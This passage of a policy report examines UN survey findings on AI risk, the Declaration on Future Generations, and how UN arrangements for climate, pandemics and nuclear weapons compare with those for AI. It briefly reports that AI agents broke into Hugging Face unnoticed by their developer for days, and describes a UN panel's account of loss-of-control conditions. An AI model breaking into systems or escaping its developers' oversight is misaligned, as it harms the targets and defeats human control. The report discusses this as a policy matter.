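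Some of these respondents may have expected only the bias, misinformation and inequality in the UN's definition by 2031, rather than a catastrophe. The 42 per cent is the share of respondents who chose that answer, not their estimate of the probability of harm. The question was about when the harm would come, and it had no suitable answer for people who thought it never would. They could choose "after 2050" or "don't know", and the UN left "don't know" out of the percentages.

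The figure could also understate how many people expected harm by 2031, because it leaves out those who thought AI was already doing serious damage. The UN did not publish how many people held that view.

### What changed in 2026

The second edition surveyed 1,300 people from 155 countries, up from 136 countries two years earlier. They responded between 19 February and 24 April 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN survey shows rising fears of major war* (2026).

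The United Nations summary of the results highlighted a sharp rise in concern about AI and other frontier technologies, including the concentration of power they make possible. New pandemics and biorisks fell the most in importance. Inaction on climate change still ranked first, though respondents rated environmental risks as a group slightly less important than before. Political risks, especially large-scale war, became a central concern.

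How far AI climbed is harder to establish, because neither the UN's web summary nor the coverage by Xinhua, allAfrica and Hürriyet Daily News gives AI's importance score or rank for 2026. According to the UN News story on allAfrica, large-scale war was the only risk in the top six on all four of the survey's measures (importance, imminence, links to other risks, and lack of preparedness). AI ranked fifth for lack of preparedness, so it must have missed the top six on at least one of the other three measures, which may or may not have been importance.

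Xinhua reported that AI ranked 24th of the 28 risks for preparedness in 2026, with technology-driven power concentration 22nd, cybersecurity breakdown 26th and geoengineering disasters 27th. In 2024, AI had tied with power concentration and geoengineering for 21st to 23rd place, so it fell one to three places. The ranks can't show whether respondents thought institutions had become less able to deal with AI or better able to deal with other risks. Guterres wrote in the foreword that people saw institutions as less able to act, but he was writing about political risks and war.

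Respondents in 2026 thought multilateral institutions were least prepared for technological risks. The 2024 scores showed the same pattern, with the four technological risks averaging about 4.05 for preparedness and every other category averaging at least 4.25.

Large-scale war moved the most, but news reports described the change differently. UN News reported that war had climbed 16 places "up the rankings", while Xinhua and Hürriyet Daily News specified that this was the ranking of imminence, or how soon respondents expected each risk to occur. War cannot have risen 16 places in importance, because it was already tenth on that measure in 2024. It did rise at least four places in importance, finishing in the top six.

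Xinhua also listed other large moves, with financial crisis and supply chain collapse each rising 12 places, cybersecurity breakdown rising seven, biodiversity decline falling 17 and biorisks falling eight. These figures almost certainly refer to imminence too, since biodiversity fell furthest on Xinhua's list but pandemics and biorisks lost the most importance. AI was not among the large moves Xinhua listed, which suggests that its sharp rise was mainly in importance.

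### Regional differences

In 2024, AI was among the ten most important risks in two of the survey's seven regions, but not in the Europe and Northern America region.

| Risk | Regions where it was in the top ten in 2024 | Reported position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Inaction on climate change | All seven | High in every region |
| New pandemic | Eastern and South-Eastern Asia; Sub-Saharan Africa | In no region's top ten |
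| Biorisks | Eastern and South-Eastern Asia; Latin America and the Caribbean | In no region's top ten |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Northern Africa and Western Asia | Entered the top ten in Central and Southern Asia, Sub-Saharan Africa and Oceania |
| AI | Eastern and South-Eastern Asia; Northern Africa and Western Asia | AI-related risks entered the top ten in Europe and Northern America; concern grew in Eastern and South-Eastern Asia |
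| Large-scale war | Europe and Northern America; Northern Africa and Western Asia; Sub-Saharan Africa | In all seven top tens |

The two regions most worried about AI in 2024 supplied 161 of the 1,111 responses, while Europe and Northern America supplied 514. The UN appears to have used unweighted averages, which would have given Europeans and North Americans by far the most influence on AI's overall rank. A survey with more Asian respondents might have ranked AI higher.

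By the same reasoning, AI's overall importance probably rose when AI-related risks entered the top ten in Europe and Northern America. But UN News did not specify which risks it counted as AI-related. They could include technology-driven power concentration, which had its own entry, as well as AI itself. This matters because laws to stop a few companies from becoming too powerful would differ from laws to keep people in control of AI systems.

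Small samples make some of the other regional changes less reliable. Only 27 people in Oceania answered the first survey, so a few replies could have moved weapons of mass destruction into or out of its top ten. The UN did not test why concern varied between regions, so the survey provides no evidence on whether people in East Asia worry more about AI because their economies depend heavily on digital industries.

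### Why the answers changed

Respondents had finished answering by 24 April, before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in in July and before Anthropic and OpenAI announced the cryptographic weaknesses on 5 December, so neither event can explain the rise in concern about AI. If these events increased concern, a survey now would probably find more worry about AI than the second edition did.

A better explanation is that AI became much more capable and more widely used between the two surveys. More respondents may have used it at work, seen its mistakes or read about its dangers. Concern about the power of technology companies rose over the same period, which fits this explanation. But no published result links respondents' own experience of AI to their ratings, so it remains an inference.

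The UN attributed the fall in concern about pandemics to the time that had passed since COVID-19. This is also plausible, because people tend to find a danger easier to imagine soon after they have lived through it. Hürriyet Daily News reported that respondents rated pandemics and biological threats as less important than in 2024, so the fall was not just a result of other risks moving up. But the published results do not show that respondents lowered their ratings because the memory of COVID-19 had faded. Some may have thought that governments had prepared better.

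Respondents identified 705 connections between risks, and the strongest was between geopolitical tensions and large-scale war. As tensions grew, people who saw this connection had reason to expect war sooner, which partly explains why war rose 16 places in the imminence ranking. The ranking reflects respondents' views and doesn't confirm that war had actually become more imminent.

AI-related risks rose within Europe and Northern America, so a change in the regional mix of respondents can't fully explain the new concern about AI. But the respondents from that region may also have differed between the two surveys. The UN could test this by comparing the answers of people who took part in both, if it kept a way of matching them.

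### The World Economic Forum's results

A separate World Economic Forum survey supports the view that people expect AI to become more harmful. Between 12 August and 22 September 2025, about six months before the UN's second survey, the Forum's experts ranked "Adverse outcomes of AI" 30th of 33 risks over the next two years but fifth over the next ten. This was the largest rise of any risk, according to the Forum.

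These ranks aren't directly comparable with AI's 17th place in the UN's first edition. According to Carrier Management (2026), a publication for insurance executives, the Forum ranked risks over two and ten years by their average severity. The UN also counted likelihood and asked about the whole period to 2050. A severe but improbable disaster can therefore rank much higher in the Forum's report than in the UN's.

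The Forum's low two-year ranking for AI is also consistent with the 42 per cent in the UN's first survey. Someone could expect AI to cause serious harm in five years but only mild harm in the next two. The Forum also listed misinformation and cyber insecurity separately, ranking them second and sixth over two years. AI can make both worse, so its low rank may leave out much of the harm that respondents expected it to cause soon.

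The Forum's results also suggest a problem with the UN's decision to combine AI with other frontier technologies. The Forum's experts ranked AI 5th among risks over the next ten years and those other technologies 25th. If the UN's respondents held similar views, some may have rated the combined entry lower than they would have rated AI alone.

Both organisations found that environmental dangers worried people more than AI did in the long run. The UN's respondents ranked climate inaction first in both editions, and environmental risks led the World Economic Forum's ten-year ranking. The Forum also found that biodiversity loss rose most in severity between the two-year and ten-year outlooks. The UN's respondents may have seen biodiversity loss as severe but expected most of the damage later, which could help explain why it fell so far in the UN's ranking of imminence.

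### AI in the four scenarios

The UN's survey findings also shaped the four scenarios in the 2024 edition. The UN Futures Lab started with the ten risks that respondents had linked most strongly to other risks. It then built each scenario around a shock from a different group of Global Vulnerabilities: environmental risks, societal risks, technological risks and disinformation. None of the four shocks is an AI failure or a nuclear attack.

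In "Breakdown", the scenario of collapsing ice shelves, AI helps some countries and companies monitor environmental changes, so they can protect their own people. They then use this advantage to gain economic, political and military strength. Most other countries can't act in time because cooperation on data and cybersecurity has collapsed. The AI works as intended, and the harm comes from unequal access to it.

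In the "Status Quo" scenario, a campaign of convincing fake videos shows a country preparing for war against one of its allies. Many countries cannot tell real videos from fakes, and some respond by cutting their networks off from one another. Governments then spend heavily on data centres and frontier technologies, which increases pollution and fossil fuel use. The scenario never mentions AI, although AI would be an obvious way to produce such videos and translate them quickly into local languages.

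The shock in "Progress" is a pandemic. Governments and companies share information and vaccines, and their success leads to better cooperation on data, satellite imaging and AI. That cooperation helps them develop international rules for frontier technologies. Wealthier countries still get most of the benefits, and technology develops faster than regulation.

In the "Breakthrough" scenario, governments and companies repair a worldwide cybersecurity failure, then work together on AI, quantum computing and new energy technologies and introduce them safely across the world. The UN did not explain what caused the failure. Nothing in the scenario suggests that an AI agent was responsible, though one could have been.

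The UN had reasonable grounds for choosing a cybersecurity failure as the technological shock. Of the three technological vulnerabilities, it had the highest importance score and the lowest preparedness score, and, unlike AI, it was among the ten risks with the strongest connections to others. But the choice meant that the UN missed an opportunity to study the problems particular to an AI emergency. For example, officials might need to persuade a company to shut down a profitable model or find every copy of a system that was still spreading, and restoring a broken network would not prepare them for either task.

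In the two more hopeful scenarios, governments learn to manage AI after successfully dealing with another problem. Cooperation on a pandemic could build trust that helps with AI, but it would not give officials technical knowledge of AI models or access to company records. A serious AI accident might also happen before a pandemic prompts that cooperation.

The scenarios also do not show that cooperation would prevent disaster, because their better outcomes follow partly from the modellers' assumptions. The United Nations designed the scenarios to illustrate different degrees of cooperation, and the modellers had to assume which variables each story would affect and by how much. The scenarios are still useful for testing plans if planners also ask what could go wrong when governments cooperate well.

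### What the UN promised to do next

Guterres ended the first edition with three commitments. The UN would immediately create a task team on risks in the "information ecosystem", the ways people produce, share and receive information. The other two commitments were the operating procedures for complex global shocks and a second Global Risk Report, which would track changes in perceptions and report on progress in reducing global risks.

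None of these commitments was specifically about AI. The task team had the closest connection, because people can use AI to create and spread false material. But its assignment was to study how misinformation and disinformation affected the UN's own work, through research, risk assessments and response plans. It could examine fake videos about peacekeepers, for example, without considering loss of control over AI or AI-assisted cyberattacks.

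Only one of the 11 vulnerabilities on the list, misinformation and disinformation, received a commitment of its own. As with AI, Guterres made no new promise on pandemics, biodiversity or cybersecurity, though the operating procedures could help with a sudden crisis in any of these fields.

The UN released the second edition more than three months before its deadline at the end of 2026. Neither the UN's summary of it nor the reports by Xinhua, allAfrica and Hürriyet Daily News include new commitments on AI or any other risk. In the foreword, Guterres urged people to use the findings wisely and to act "while cooperation can still shape a safer course", without specifying what anyone should do about AI.

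## What does the Declaration on Future Generations ask governments to do about AI?

Governments negotiated and adopted the Declaration on Future Generations, unlike the Global Risk Reports, which contain the opinions of survey respondents. The Declaration does not mention artificial intelligence, but governments promised in it to reduce the risks of "existing, new and emerging technologies", to use strategic foresight and to prepare for global shocks. These promises can all apply to AI, but they are so general that a government could keep them with almost any AI policy.

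### How governments organised the text

The Declaration on Future Generations has four parts. The preamble sets out governments' reasons for acting and defines future generations. Ten guiding principles follow, then thirteen commitments introduced by the words "we hereby pledge to". The last part lists nine actions for carrying out the commitments. The ninth action covers the UN's own arrangements, including a possible envoy and a review.

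Governments defined future generations as "all those generations that do not yet exist, and who will inherit this planet". This excludes today's children, whom governments mentioned separately. The definition has no end date, so it covers people born in 3000 as well as in 2030.

### The provisions that apply to AI

Five provisions ask something of national governments that could affect how they deal with AI.

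| Provision | What a government would have to do | Could anyone tell that it had not? |
|---|---|---|
| Principle 6: promote the "responsible and ethical use" of technology | Encourage good practice and cooperate with other countries on research | Hardly, because governments did not define responsible use |
| Commitment 9: mitigate the risks of technology through "effective, inclusive and equitable governance" | Have some rules or institutions for AI | Only if it had none |
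| Action 1: use strategic foresight and make governance more anticipatory | Study possible futures and use the results in planning | Partly: outsiders could look for a foresight office, but it need not study AI |
| Action 3: promote impact assessments and develop stronger risk analyses | Encourage officials to examine the long-term effects of policies | Partly: published assessments would be evidence, but no particular policy needs one |
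| Action 4: invest in capacity to prepare for global shocks | Spend money on preparedness | Partly: budgets show spending, but there is no minimum |

Suppose one government requires developers to test frontier AI systems before release, while another publishes a voluntary code of ethics and gives AI companies tax breaks. Both could claim to have effective governance, and no court or committee is responsible for judging those claims.

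Much of the Declaration's wording on technology is about access. In the ninth commitment, governments promised to narrow digital divides, help poorer countries build scientific skills, and promote the transfer of technology on agreed terms. These are reasonable aims for countries with few computers and engineers. But wider access does not make a dangerous system safer, and an AI catastrophe could harm people in countries that never used the system.

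Governments said little about intergenerational equity, the idea that each generation should treat later ones fairly. In the preamble, they observed that many legal systems, cultures and religions promote it, but they did not commit to any test of fairness. A government could therefore allow a risky AI project without having to show that the benefits to people today justified the danger to their descendants.

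The promise to use foresight may be the most useful one for AI. Officials who seriously studied the next thirty years would probably come across the possibility of losing control of AI systems. They could then ask what evidence of safety a developer should provide, or who could shut a system down. But a government could also keep this promise without studying AI at all, for example by looking only at pensions and sea levels.

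### Climate, health and peace

Of the four dangers, governments named only climate change in the Declaration. The words "pandemic" and "nuclear" do not appear in it.

Governments used their strongest verbs for the environment, pledging to "prioritize urgent action" on critical environmental challenges, reduce disaster risk and reverse the degradation of ecosystems. On climate change itself, they only reaffirmed "the importance of accelerating action", but they based this on countries' "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities". That phrase comes from the Paris Agreement, a treaty that sets out what governments should do about climate change, and it means that richer countries and larger polluters should generally do more.

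Governments pledged to protect the right to "the highest attainable standard of physical and mental health", a phrase from a 1966 human rights treaty. The measures they listed include universal health coverage and fair access to vaccines. These would help in a pandemic, but governments did not mention monitoring for outbreaks or preventing laboratory accidents.

In the Declaration, governments promised to promote stability and resolve conflicts peacefully, in line with the UN Charter, which binds every member state. They made no promise on disarmament.

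None of these pledges has a deadline or a numerical target. Older treaties make the promises on climate, health and peace more precise, but governments did not link the technology pledge to any other agreement, not even their own Global Digital Compact.

### What Guterres proposed in 2023

In the policy brief *To Think and Act for Future Generations* (United Nations, 2023), Guterres had explained what he wanted from a declaration. He drew on a paper by diplomats from Fiji and the Netherlands, who had held three consultations and received 75 written submissions, according to their covering letter (United Nations, 2022).

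He proposed an envoy for future generations, better use of foresight and data, a declaration, and a permanent forum where governments could discuss the subject. He wrote that decisions made today were already affecting people not yet born, and claimed there was "no trade-off" between meeting present needs and considering future ones. His best example was the ozone layer, which governments had begun to restore by acting together.

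Guterres was much more direct about extreme risks than governments later were. He warned that "extinction-level threats and catastrophic risks" could permanently damage the welfare of future generations, or prevent their survival, if governments managed them badly. He listed poor stewardship of emerging technologies among the same dangers. He also quoted the diplomats' view that present generations must "halt and prevent developments that could threaten the survival of future generations", with new technologies among the examples.

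His brief included sixteen suggestions for the content of the declaration. In five of them, he wanted governments to:

- recognise that the world had entered an era of existential threats and catastrophic risks
- accept a duty to protect future generations from foreseeable harm
- identify the issues that mattered most to future people, including the safe development of technology
- commit to the continued existence of humanity
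- welcome a regular report on global risks

Governments kept only the point about technology and weakened it. They also left out a commitment to identify, manage and monitor existential risks, which Guterres said some states had requested.

But his proposal contained no warning about AI for governments to remove. The brief names AI only in an annex listing dozens of earlier texts, in the title of a 2021 recommendation on AI ethics. A commitment to humanity's survival would have given campaigners a clear phrase to quote in debates about AI, but they would still have had to persuade governments that AI threatened human survival.

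### How the wording changed

Diplomats from Jamaica and the Netherlands led the negotiations. They issued the United Nations' *Zero Draft of the Declaration on Future Generations* in March 2024, followed by three revisions. They presented the second revision at a meeting on 8 July, where the European Union made a statement, *Presentation of the Rev.2 of the Declaration on Future Generations* (2024).

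| Subject | Zero draft | Revision 1 | Revision 2 | Revision 3 | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology principle | "Safe, secure and trustworthy" technology | Adds "ethical" | Same, with a placeholder | "Responsible and ethical use" | As in revision 3 |
| Technology risks | Mitigate them in a "safe manner", as in the Global Digital Compact | Same | Same, with a placeholder | No "safe manner" and no link to the Compact | As in revision 3 |
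| Catastrophic or existential risk | Not named | Not named | Not named | Not named | Not named |
| Nuclear weapons | Not named | Not named | Not named | Seek "a safer world without nuclear weapons" | Not named |
| Envoy | "Encourage" the Secretary-General to appoint one | Same | "Request" that he do so | "Take note of" his proposal | As in revision 3 |
| Review and reporting | Options include an annual forum and an annual report | Same | Options include a review every five years and periodic reports | One meeting and one report | As in revision 3 |

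Both technology paragraphs included the word "safe" until the third revision. The United Nations' *REV2 Declaration on Future Generations* marked both paragraphs as placeholders, probably because other diplomats were still working on the Global Digital Compact. The *REV3 Declaration on Future Generations* replaced them with new text on fairness, openness and access. This made it harder to argue that a government had promised to keep AI safe, though a government could still hardly claim that "responsible" technology might be unsafe.

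Negotiators also removed language about harm and obligation. The United Nations' *REV1 Declaration on Future Generations* dropped the zero draft's warning that some challenges, if unaddressed, "will compound harm to future generations". The zero draft also referred to the "rights" of future generations to prosper, which negotiators changed to their "ability" and finally their "opportunity" to do so. The "obligations" that governments reaffirmed in the first two texts became a "pledge" in the second revision. These changes matter for AI because a right gives someone a claim against others, which an opportunity usually doesn't.

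The weaker technology wording was part of a wider retreat from firm promises. The zero draft also included a pledge to "guarantee climate justice", but in the adopted text governments only noted that the concept was important "for some".

Little public evidence shows who asked for which change. The record of the UN General Assembly's *18th plenary meeting* (2024), held two weeks after the summit, contains a complaint from a group of 16 countries, including China, Russia and Pakistan, that the negotiators had rewritten the texts instead of letting governments negotiate line by line. The same group regretted that the Pact did not call for an "open, fair, inclusive and non-discriminatory environment" for scientific and technological development. The Declaration has very similar wording, without "non-discriminatory", from the third revision onwards. This suggests that the group influenced the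 new technology text, but it doesn't prove that its members wanted the word "safe" removed.

At the meeting, Egypt expressed "immense regret" that the Declaration no longer included nuclear disarmament, but did not name the countries that had it removed. Australia and Canada regretted that the Declaration did not mention sexual and reproductive health. Several speakers discussed AI in connection with the Global Digital Compact, but none complained that the Declaration omitted it.

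### Do duties to future people require limits on AI?

Guterres's brief contains most of an argument for limiting extreme AI risk, although he did not apply it to AI. It starts from the premise that people have a duty to protect later generations from serious, foreseeable harm. Future people cannot vote, bargain or sue, so they depend entirely on the restraint of people alive now. If an AI system permanently escaped human control, every later generation would bear the consequences and none could reverse them. Governments should therefore forbid AI projects that are too likely to cause this, even if people alive today would like the benefits.

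The first step is widely accepted, since few people think it would be acceptable to bury leaking nuclear waste simply because the leak would begin in 200 years. It is harder to establish whether any AI project is dangerous enough for the conclusion to follow. *Long view leadership on existential threats*, the Future of Life Institute's open letter on climate change, pandemics, nuclear weapons and AI, called for decisive action but conceded that nobody yet knew how significant the risks from AI would be. The break-in at Hugging Face has since shown that a developer can fail for days to notice what its own agents are doing. This is evidence of weak control, but it falls far short of showing that control has been permanently lost.

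A duty to future people could also be a reason to develop AI faster. If AI helped to cure diseases or provide cheap clean energy, later generations would benefit too. This weakens the case for stopping all AI research, but it is a weaker objection to limits on the most dangerous projects, because humanity could still cure a disease ten years late but could not recover from extinction. Some people who are ill now would die because of the delay, however, so Guterres's claim that there is no trade-off is hard to defend in the case of AI.

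Extinction raises a further problem because it would prevent future people from existing, and some philosophers doubt that anyone can wrong a person who never exists. The Declaration's definition doesn't cover this case either, because it refers to generations "who will inherit this planet" and so assumes that there will be some. Guterres's proposed commitment to the continued existence of humanity would have covered it. The omission matters less for a disaster that left survivors permanently under the control of an AI system or a small group that commanded one, because those people would exist and could be wronged.

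Someone who accepts the whole argument may still object that the Declaration requires nothing in particular. At the October meeting, the United Kingdom said the Declaration "is not a legal document" and cannot impose obligations or liability on anyone. The United States said the Pact and its annexes did not create or change any rights or obligations under international law. Governments also did not say how much risk was acceptable, so a minister could endorse every principle and still approve any AI project.

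Peace Child International, a youth organisation, had made a broader version of this criticism months earlier in its *Comments on the Zero Draft of the UN Declaration on Future Generations*. It complained that governments were repeating promises they had failed to keep for decades. It thought most of the commitments had little to do with existential threats, and pointed out that nobody had estimated their cost. It wanted universities and think tanks in every country to study exactly which present activities would harm future people, and then international laws to prohibit those activities.

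Peace Child International's criticism of vague promises was sound, and it applies even more strongly to the technology wording that governments adopted. Its research network was also practical, at an estimated cost of a few million dollars. But it also proposed abolishing war, the Security Council veto and fossil fuels. Governments could not even agree to keep a mention of a world without nuclear weapons in the Declaration, so they were never going to accept all that. Peace Child International also proposed no limits on AI, which it mentioned only as a way to make global government cheaper.

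Supporters reply that vague texts can shape later law. Before the summit, Hale, Chalali and Salinas Leyva (2024) wrote in *A Voice and Forum for Future Generations in the United Nations* that the Declaration's purpose was "not simply symbolic". The General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as a non-binding text in 1948, and in 1966 governments turned much of it into two binding treaties. Judges can also use the principles in such texts to interpret existing law. In its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice told states to consider the interests of future generations when carrying out their obligations.

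The British statement partly supports this reply, since a government has little reason to disclaim liability for a text it believes no court will use. But formal disclaimers make it harder for judges to conclude that governments meant to accept a legal duty. The court in the climate case also had several treaties to interpret, while a court considering frontier AI would have far less law to interpret in light of future generations' interests.

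Principles can also go unused for a long time. *Future proofing EU law* (Sulyok, 2025) found that EU institutions had largely neglected European Union law's provisions on future generations or interpreted them in ways that weakened them. Sulyok argues that the same provisions could justify much stronger protection. The Declaration may be similar, since governments could cite it to support limits on dangerous AI but could also safely ignore it if they didn't want such limits.

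### The Stimson Center's proposals

In April 2025, Yusuf, Mueller-Kaler and Lozano-Jaramillo of the Stimson Center proposed ways to connect the Declaration with the Global Digital Compact in *Governing AI for the Future of Humanity*. They noted that nobody had yet tried to reconcile the two texts. They thought the Declaration could supply the long-term perspective for governing AI, and the Compact could supply the institutions.

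The first proposal was a Global AI Foresight Network, in which governments, companies and researchers would exchange information about possible developments in AI. Members could scan for new capabilities and gaps in regulation, or use backcasting, which starts with a desired future and works backwards to the steps needed to reach it. For example, officials might start from a world in which frontier models must be independently tested before release, then work out which laws and laboratories that would require. The network would complement the scientific panel on AI that governments had agreed to set up under the Compact.

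The second proposal, an Earth Stewardship Initiative, would turn the inactive Trusteeship Council into a forum on AI and on shared resources such as the oceans. It would examine the long-term consequences of decisions and pass its findings to the UN and the G20, a group of major economies. This proposal is less likely to succeed, because member states had already rejected Guterres's similar plan for the Council.

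Neither body would have the power to limit a risky project. Yusuf and colleagues discussed biased algorithms, economic disruption, cybersecurity and AI weapons, but not human extinction or the loss of control over AI systems. The foresight network could still be valuable if it gave governments earlier warning of dangerous capabilities. AI companies would have to share what they knew about unreleased models for this to happen, and the proposal does not explain why they would.

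### What has happened since 2024

The UN announced in October 2024 that Guterres would appoint an envoy, according to the Stimson Center's *Who Could Be the Special Envoy for Future Generations?* (2024). A senior official promised the appointment "in the coming weeks", according to Tilbury's *Future Generations in Global Governance* (2026). But in June 2025 the member states' budget committee refused to fund the post. Guterres's office finished the envoy's terms of reference anyway, then put the appointment "temporarily on hold" because of the UN's finances and the UN80 reforms, according to the United Nations' *Paragraph 32(a)*, an entry in the official tracker.

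The post was still vacant in August 2026, so the decision may pass to Guterres's successor. The School of International Futures, a charity that promotes foresight, has suggested paying for the envoy with philanthropic money. Its paper *A UN Champion for Future Generations Cannot Wait* summarises the job as helping governments and the UN to apply the Declaration and connecting it with other negotiations. An envoy could use the second task to raise extreme risks in talks on AI, but would have no power over the outcome.

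According to the United Nations' *Paragraph 31*, Guterres's office was setting up a network of officials responsible for future generations across the UN, due by 30 June 2026. Jamaica and the Netherlands have also formed a group of governments to promote the Declaration.

Many of the best-known national measures are older than the Declaration. Yusuf and colleagues list Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which saves oil and gas revenue for later generations, and a 2015 law that requires public bodies in Wales to consider the long-term effects of their decisions. *Why a UN Envoy for Future Generations Cannot Wait*, from the School of International Futures, gives more recent examples, including a futures caucus in Kenya's Senate and public debates in Norway about how to use the country's wealth. None of these is specifically about AI, though Welsh officials could consider their law when buying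 an AI system.

The European Union has gone furthest. In March 2026 the European Commission adopted a strategy on fairness between generations and described it as a contribution to the Pact for the Future. Tilbury reports that the Commission will create an index of inequality between generations and check how major proposals affect young people. A commissioner is responsible for the strategy, and a progress report is due in early 2028. However, the Centre for Future Generations' *Europe is finally thinking about the future* criticises the strategy for its lack of attention to technology. The EU does regulate AI through its AI Act, but adopted it before the Declaration existed.

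Governments will review the Declaration at a high-level meeting during the General Assembly session that opens in September 2028. The Secretary-General must first report on what they have done. UN staff were due to start collecting information for the report by 31 March 2026 but had not begun when the United Nations' tracker, *Paragraph 32(c)*, was last updated. In July 2026, governments agreed that the wider 2028 review of the Pact should turn its 56 actions into measurable outcomes, according to IISD (2026). For AI, governments would first have to choose something to measure, such as how many countries require independent safety tests of frontier models.

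## What does the UN have in place for climate, pandemics and nuclear weapons that it lacks for AI, and why?

Governments set goals for climate change and nuclear weapons long ago, though they have often failed to meet them. On AI, they have created a scientific panel and a regular forum for discussion, but they have not agreed on binding rules, inspections or a measurable goal.

| | Climate change | Pandemics | Nuclear weapons | AI |
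|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body that assesses the evidence | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, since 1988 | Several expert committees, no single panel | Panel on the effects of nuclear war, created in 2024 | Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, created in 2025 |
| Binding rules | Paris Agreement, under which countries choose their own targets | International Health Regulations; the Pandemic Agreement is not yet in force | Non-Proliferation Treaty; four nuclear-armed states are outside it | None at the UN |
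| Verification | Reports and expert review, without penalties | Mostly self-assessment | Inspections in states without nuclear weapons | None |
| Goal in the Pact for the Future | Limit warming to 1.5°C | No action of its own | A world free of nuclear weapons, without a date | Better international governance of AI, without a target |

### How well the older arrangements work

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses published research for governments. Hundreds of scientists write its reports, and government delegates then approve the summaries line by line. The process takes years and lets one delegation hold up a sentence, but governments then find it hard to disown the findings.

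Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country must submit a climate plan, update it every five years and report its emissions. Each country chooses its own target and breaks no rule by missing it. Outside experts review the reports, but nobody can impose a penalty. The results have been poor. In 2025 the UN Environment Programme estimated that existing policies would lead to about 2.8°C of warming this century. The United States left the Agreement for the second time in January 2026.

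Pandemics have no counterpart to the IPCC. WHO consults separate expert committees, and in 2018 WHO and the World Bank set up a board to monitor the world's readiness. The International Health Regulations are binding, but WHO learns how well a country can carry them out mainly from that country's annual self-assessment. Visits by outside experts are voluntary. High scores before 2020 did not reliably predict how well countries coped with COVID-19.

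WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025 but left the hardest part for a later annex. Under the annex, countries would quickly share samples and genetic data from dangerous pathogens. In return, participating drug companies would offer WHO 20 per cent of the vaccines, treatments and tests they made during a pandemic, at least half of that as a donation. Negotiators had aimed to finish the annex by May 2026. Countries can't sign the Agreement until WHO's members adopt the annex, and the Agreement will take effect only after 60 of them ratify it. Even then, WHO will have no power to order a lockdown or inspect a laboratory.

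A separate treaty, in force since 1975, bans biological weapons, which could be used to start a pandemic. It has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after joining. Talks on adding inspections collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft text. American officials argued that inspectors would miss cheats and could expose companies' secrets. Opponents of AI inspections could make both arguments.

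Nuclear weapons have the strongest verification of the four. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, lets China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States keep their weapons while they negotiate disarmament. All other members promise never to acquire any. IAEA inspectors check this promise by measuring nuclear material, installing cameras and seals, and comparing what they find with a country's records. In many countries they can also ask to visit sites the government has not declared.

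The system still has large gaps. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Inspectors missed Iraq's secret programme until after the 1991 Gulf War. They also lost track of Iran's highly enriched uranium after Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. The treaty doesn't give inspectors the right to count the warheads of the five countries it allows to have them, and the last agreement limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons expired in February 2026.

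The General Assembly created the scientific panel on nuclear war only in December 2024, 79 years after the first nuclear weapons. France, Russia and the United Kingdom voted against it. The panel has 21 members and is due to report in 2027 on the effects of a nuclear war on climate, food, health and society. The previous UN study of this kind dates from the 1980s.

### What governments have agreed on AI

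For AI, governments began with the scientific panel. In the Global Digital Compact, they agreed to create it and to start a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. They also promised to promote transparency, accountability and human oversight of AI systems, make national rules more compatible, and help poorer countries build expertise. They did not say which systems would need testing, how much risk was too much, or what a company should do if its model proved dangerous.

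The General Assembly set up the panel in August 2025. Its 40 members are independent experts from all regions, and governments do not negotiate the wording of its findings. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai describes the panel's task as recording where scientists agree and where they differ, to give governments a basis for policy.

The panel works much faster than the IPCC. It released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, less than a year after its creation. The report covers seven fields, from the science of AI to child safety, and warns that clear evidence of a danger may come too late for governments to act, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

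The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first thematic brief on 21 September, two months after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. In the press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), panel co-chair Yoshua Bengio explained that researchers had long warned that people could lose control of an AI system if it had a goal its developers did not intend, was able to pursue that goal, and ran in an environment that did not stop it. He said all three conditions had now occurred together in a real system. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it refused to treat uncertainty as evidence that AI systems would stay controllable. It also suggested that AI safety might be becoming a matter of collective security.

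This is the UN's clearest scientific statement on loss of control, a danger that *Our Common Agenda* and the first Global Risk Report never mentioned. But critics have questioned the panel's independence, and Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*, reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it was assessing. Such ties give hostile governments a reason to dismiss its less well-documented warnings, though they don't show that its findings on Hugging Face are wrong, especially as OpenAI has admitted the central facts.

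The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, and the next is due in New York in May 2027, according to the UN (2026). The Dialogue is a forum for discussion and cannot make rules. Costa Rica used it to propose modest steps before the 2027 meeting: shared terms, comparable risk categories, compatible incident reports and tests in several languages. Costa Rica also hoped that countries would eventually recognise one another's tests and audits, according to an automatic transcript published by the UN.

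Outside the UN's main bodies, the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries, opened a binding AI convention for signature in 2024. The convention covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and sets no technical limits for frontier AI. China has founded a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. China's UN ambassador called it the first intergovernmental organisation for AI, according to Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026). Neither the convention nor the organisation gives inspectors the right to examine a frontier model.

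The UN's advisory body on AI considered an international AI agency in its 2024 final report but did not recommend creating one at that stage.

### Guterres's call for a framework within a year

In his last weeks in office, Guterres asked governments for some of what the UN lacks for AI. At an AI safety summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November 2026, he called on them to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks "within the next year", with "independent and credible oversight". The wording comes from Grenada Chronicle's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight* (2026), a reprinted Al Jazeera report.

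The framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, clear standards, basic transparency requirements and independent evaluation of advanced models, as well as help for countries that could not manage these alone. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) also quotes a more cautious call from Bridgetown for governments to "begin discussions". A year is enough time to begin discussions, but governments took three years to agree the Pandemic Agreement and still left out its most contested part.

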